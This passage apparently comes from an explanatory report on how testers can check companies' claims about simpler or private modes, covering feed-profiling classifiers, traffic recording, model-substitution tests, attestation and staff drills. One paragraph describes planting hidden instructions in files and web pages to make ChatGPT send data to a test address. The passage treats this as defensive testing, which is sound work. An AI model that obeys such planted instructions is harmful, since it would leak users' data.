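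4. A classifier, a program trained on feeds from other accounts, guesses from each recorded feed whether the account had watched football or cooking.

If the feed ignores viewing history, the classifier can only guess, so it should be right about half the time. The probability of getting at least 30 of 40 right by luck is

**P = [C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.001**

where C(40,30) is the number of ways to choose 30 accounts out of 40. A result this good would happen by chance about once in 900 tests, so the testers would have strong evidence that viewing history still affects the feed.

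If the classifier gets only 20 of the 40 accounts right, the test has found no leak, but a small one remains possible. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true accuracy runs from about 34% to 66%. If the feed leaks enough for the classifier to be right 60% of the time, testers who use 40 accounts and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm would notice the leak in only about one test in three. With 400 accounts and 200 correct guesses, the interval narrows to about 45% to 55%.

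The testers should also run the classifier on the ordinary, profiled feed. If it can't tell football accounts from cooking accounts there, its failure on the simpler feed doesn't show that profiling is off, because the accounts may have too little history or the classifier may be poor.

A feed can also differ between accounts for legitimate reasons. A platform may use language and location to choose posts people can understand, and age to keep some posts away from children. It may also hide posts someone has already seen, which would make feeds differ by viewing history even if the platform isn't guessing the person's interests. The histories should therefore consist of videos that are unlikely to appear in the simpler feed. Platforms often test several versions of a screen at once, which is another reason to assign the histories at random.

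Researchers have already built most of what such a test needs. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts with different interests. Each account spent a day searching for videos on its topics and watching them, then 9 or 15 days using the recommended feed. A language model processed each video's description and transcript to determine whether the account should watch and like it or skip it. The model correctly identified the topic of 95% to 98% of the videos that people had labelled. TikTok banned none of the accounts.

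Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired accounts of minors and adults with the same interests to test whether TikTok targets advertising at minors. Over ten days, TikTok showed three pairs of accounts 7,095 videos. Advertisements bought through TikTok showed no sign of profiling on the minors' accounts, as the law requires. Other promotional videos did match the minors' interests, most strongly when creators had not labelled them as advertising. Three pairs is a small sample, but the result shows why testers should look at everything on the screen, since a platform could stop profiling in the main feed and continue it in the list of suggested accounts.

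Neither team tested the feed without profiling. Automated accounts are also simpler than people, and two weeks of football videos are a poor substitute for ten years of someone's activity. A feed that passes the test with football and cooking histories could still respond to searches about depression, so testers would need to try several kinds of history.

### Recording network traffic

Testers can check a claim that an app sends no data by routing a phone's traffic through a computer that records it. They repeat the same actions many times with the switch on and off, then compare which servers the phone contacted, how much data it sent, and the contents of any messages they can decrypt. The recording should run for several days, because an app can store data and send it later.

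Leith (2021) used this method in *Mobile Handset Privacy* to compare iPhones with Android phones. Both kinds of phone kept sending diagnostic data to Apple or Google after the user had opted out. Even when idle, they contacted the companies every four and a half minutes on average.

A single forbidden message disproves the claim that nothing is sent, but a recording without one can't fully prove it. An app might send data to its own maker, whose server then passes it to an advertising company, and the phone's owner can't see that second transfer. A recording also doesn't show what a company does with the data it receives, as in the Google case.

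To test whether Lockdown Mode blocks live browsing, a tester can set up a website at an address nobody else knows, ask ChatGPT to open it, and check the website's log for visits. Traffic from the user's own device reveals little about the mode because ChatGPT's tools run on OpenAI's servers. A visit should appear in the log when the mode is off, which confirms that the test works. If one also appears when the mode is on, live browsing is still possible.

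The tester can then hide instructions in files and web pages that try to make ChatGPT send data to that address. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one success in 95% of such tests. The calculation doesn't cover new kinds of attack, such as the one Check Point found.

### Checking that the choice lasts

Persistence is the easiest of the three conditions to test because it takes only an ordinary account and some time. The tester turns on the simpler mode, then closes and reopens the app, visits its other screens, follows a link from a notification, restarts the phone, signs in on a second device and installs the next update. After each step, they check both the setting and what the product does, because a menu can show "off" after the function has come back.

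Testing a few accounts isn't enough if a company gives different users different versions. Meta gave 4% of its Dutch users the new feed controls late. A tester with ten randomly chosen accounts would have had about a 66% chance of missing those users entirely, and would have needed 74 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

These checks also go out of date, so someone has to repeat them after every major update. A regulator or consumer group is better placed to do this than the user. A setting that survived ten updates can disappear in the next, as Google Assistant's did on most Android phones.

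### Detecting a substituted language model

A person who chooses an older chatbot model has to trust that the company is still running it. The company could save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed version of the chosen one, and the answers might look much the same. Because a model's answers vary, a single odd one doesn't show that the company has switched models.

Testers can send the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measure how much the two sets of answers differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups and measure the difference again, thousands of times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the original sets, the service is probably running something else.

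Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. It typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm risk per service, chance would explain only one or two of these.

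Hidden instructions, a different randomness setting or a software error can all change a model's answers, so a difference doesn't prove that a company cheated. The test also needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights, so testers would need answers they had collected earlier under the same conditions.

A company that wants to avoid detection can make the test much weaker by substituting the model for only some requests or by using a lightly compressed version. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text work poorly in both cases. Tests work better if the service reveals the probabilities the model gave to each word, but many services don't. Selective substitution can also happen openly. When OpenAI routed sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, a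 tester who asked only for recipes and poems would not have noticed.

### Reading the code

Inspecting the code can settle questions that no outside test can. If the program that builds the simpler feed has no access to viewing history, the feed can't use it for any account. An inspector can also find rare exceptions that a two-week test would probably miss, such as a line of code that turns profiling back on during an election.

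But the inspector has to know that the company is running the same code. Companies often turn functions on and off through settings on their servers, so identical code can behave differently for two users. Outsiders can build open-source software such as Firefox themselves and compare it with the version Mozilla distributes, but on a closed platform they depend on what the company shows them.

Machine learning makes inspection harder. An input called "regional popularity" may look harmless but include a score that another system calculated from the user's clicks. The inspector has to trace every input to its source through the many connected systems of a large platform. A language model's weights are even harder to interpret, because nobody can read billions of numbers and see how the model will respond to a particular request.

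### Hardware attestation

Attestation can show whether a server is running the same code an inspector read. When the server starts, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a built-in secret key. The user's device sends data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a published list.

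Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for each version, and iPhones send requests only to servers verified to be running a published version. A chatbot company could include the model's weights in the fingerprint. Users could then verify they were getting the same older model every time, which no statistical test can guarantee.

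The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is any good. If the published program profiles people, attestation proves only that this program is running, so someone still has to inspect the code. The guarantee also doesn't cover data the program sends to a server outside the system.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment can connect a device to a server's memory, extract the secret keys from some Intel and AMD systems, and forge their attestations. The attack requires physical access, which keeps most criminals out, but the company being checked usually owns the servers or rents them from a business partner. Attestation therefore protects better against a careless employee or a hacker than against a company determined to deceive its users.

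### Practice drills

Some fallbacks depend on people, and technical tests can't show whether those people are ready. In a drill, an organisation turns off the automated part and has its staff do the work. It then measures how long they take, how many mistakes they make and how much work piles up.

A small drill can hide a lack of capacity. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 1,000 queries an hour, and its fallback is ten employees who can each answer six an hour. A drill with 50 queries would go well. But if the assistant failed completely for an hour, 940 customers would still be waiting at the end of it, and the employees would need almost 16 more hours to answer them, even if no new queries arrived.

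Warning people in advance also makes a drill less informative. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded consistently to emergencies such as a stall when these happened as they did in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A 737 MAX pilot who performs well in a scheduled simulator session may therefore struggle with an unexpected false stall warning.

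The changeover in a surprise drill can itself cause harm, so organisations should run dangerous drills in a simulator or have the automation ready to take over again. They also have to repeat drills, because staff leave and skills fade.

### Which test fits which claim

Each test in the table can prove a claim false, but passing it doesn't prove the claim true. Ordinary users can run some of the tests, while others need a research team or the company's cooperation.

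| Claim | Test that could refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| "No profiling" | Accounts with different histories get feeds that a classifier can tell apart | Many test accounts, and a way to record their feeds |
| "No data sent" | A traffic recording shows forbidden messages with the switch off | A device the tester controls, and ideally a way to decrypt its traffic |
| "No data kept or used" | Internal records or code show that the company stores or uses the data | The company's systems, through an audit, a regulator or a court |
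| "Older model" | Answers differ from those of a trusted copy by more than chance allows, or the attested fingerprint doesn't match | A trusted copy or saved answers for the comparison, or attestation hardware and a published fingerprint |
| "No tools" | ChatGPT visits a secret web address or changes something in a connected test account | An ordinary account, a website and its log |
| "Your choice is saved" | The full mode returns after a restart, a change of screen or an update | Ordinary accounts on several devices, checked repeatedly |
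| "Staff can take over" | Work piles up or errors rise in an unannounced drill | The organisation's staff, and a safe way to turn the automation off |
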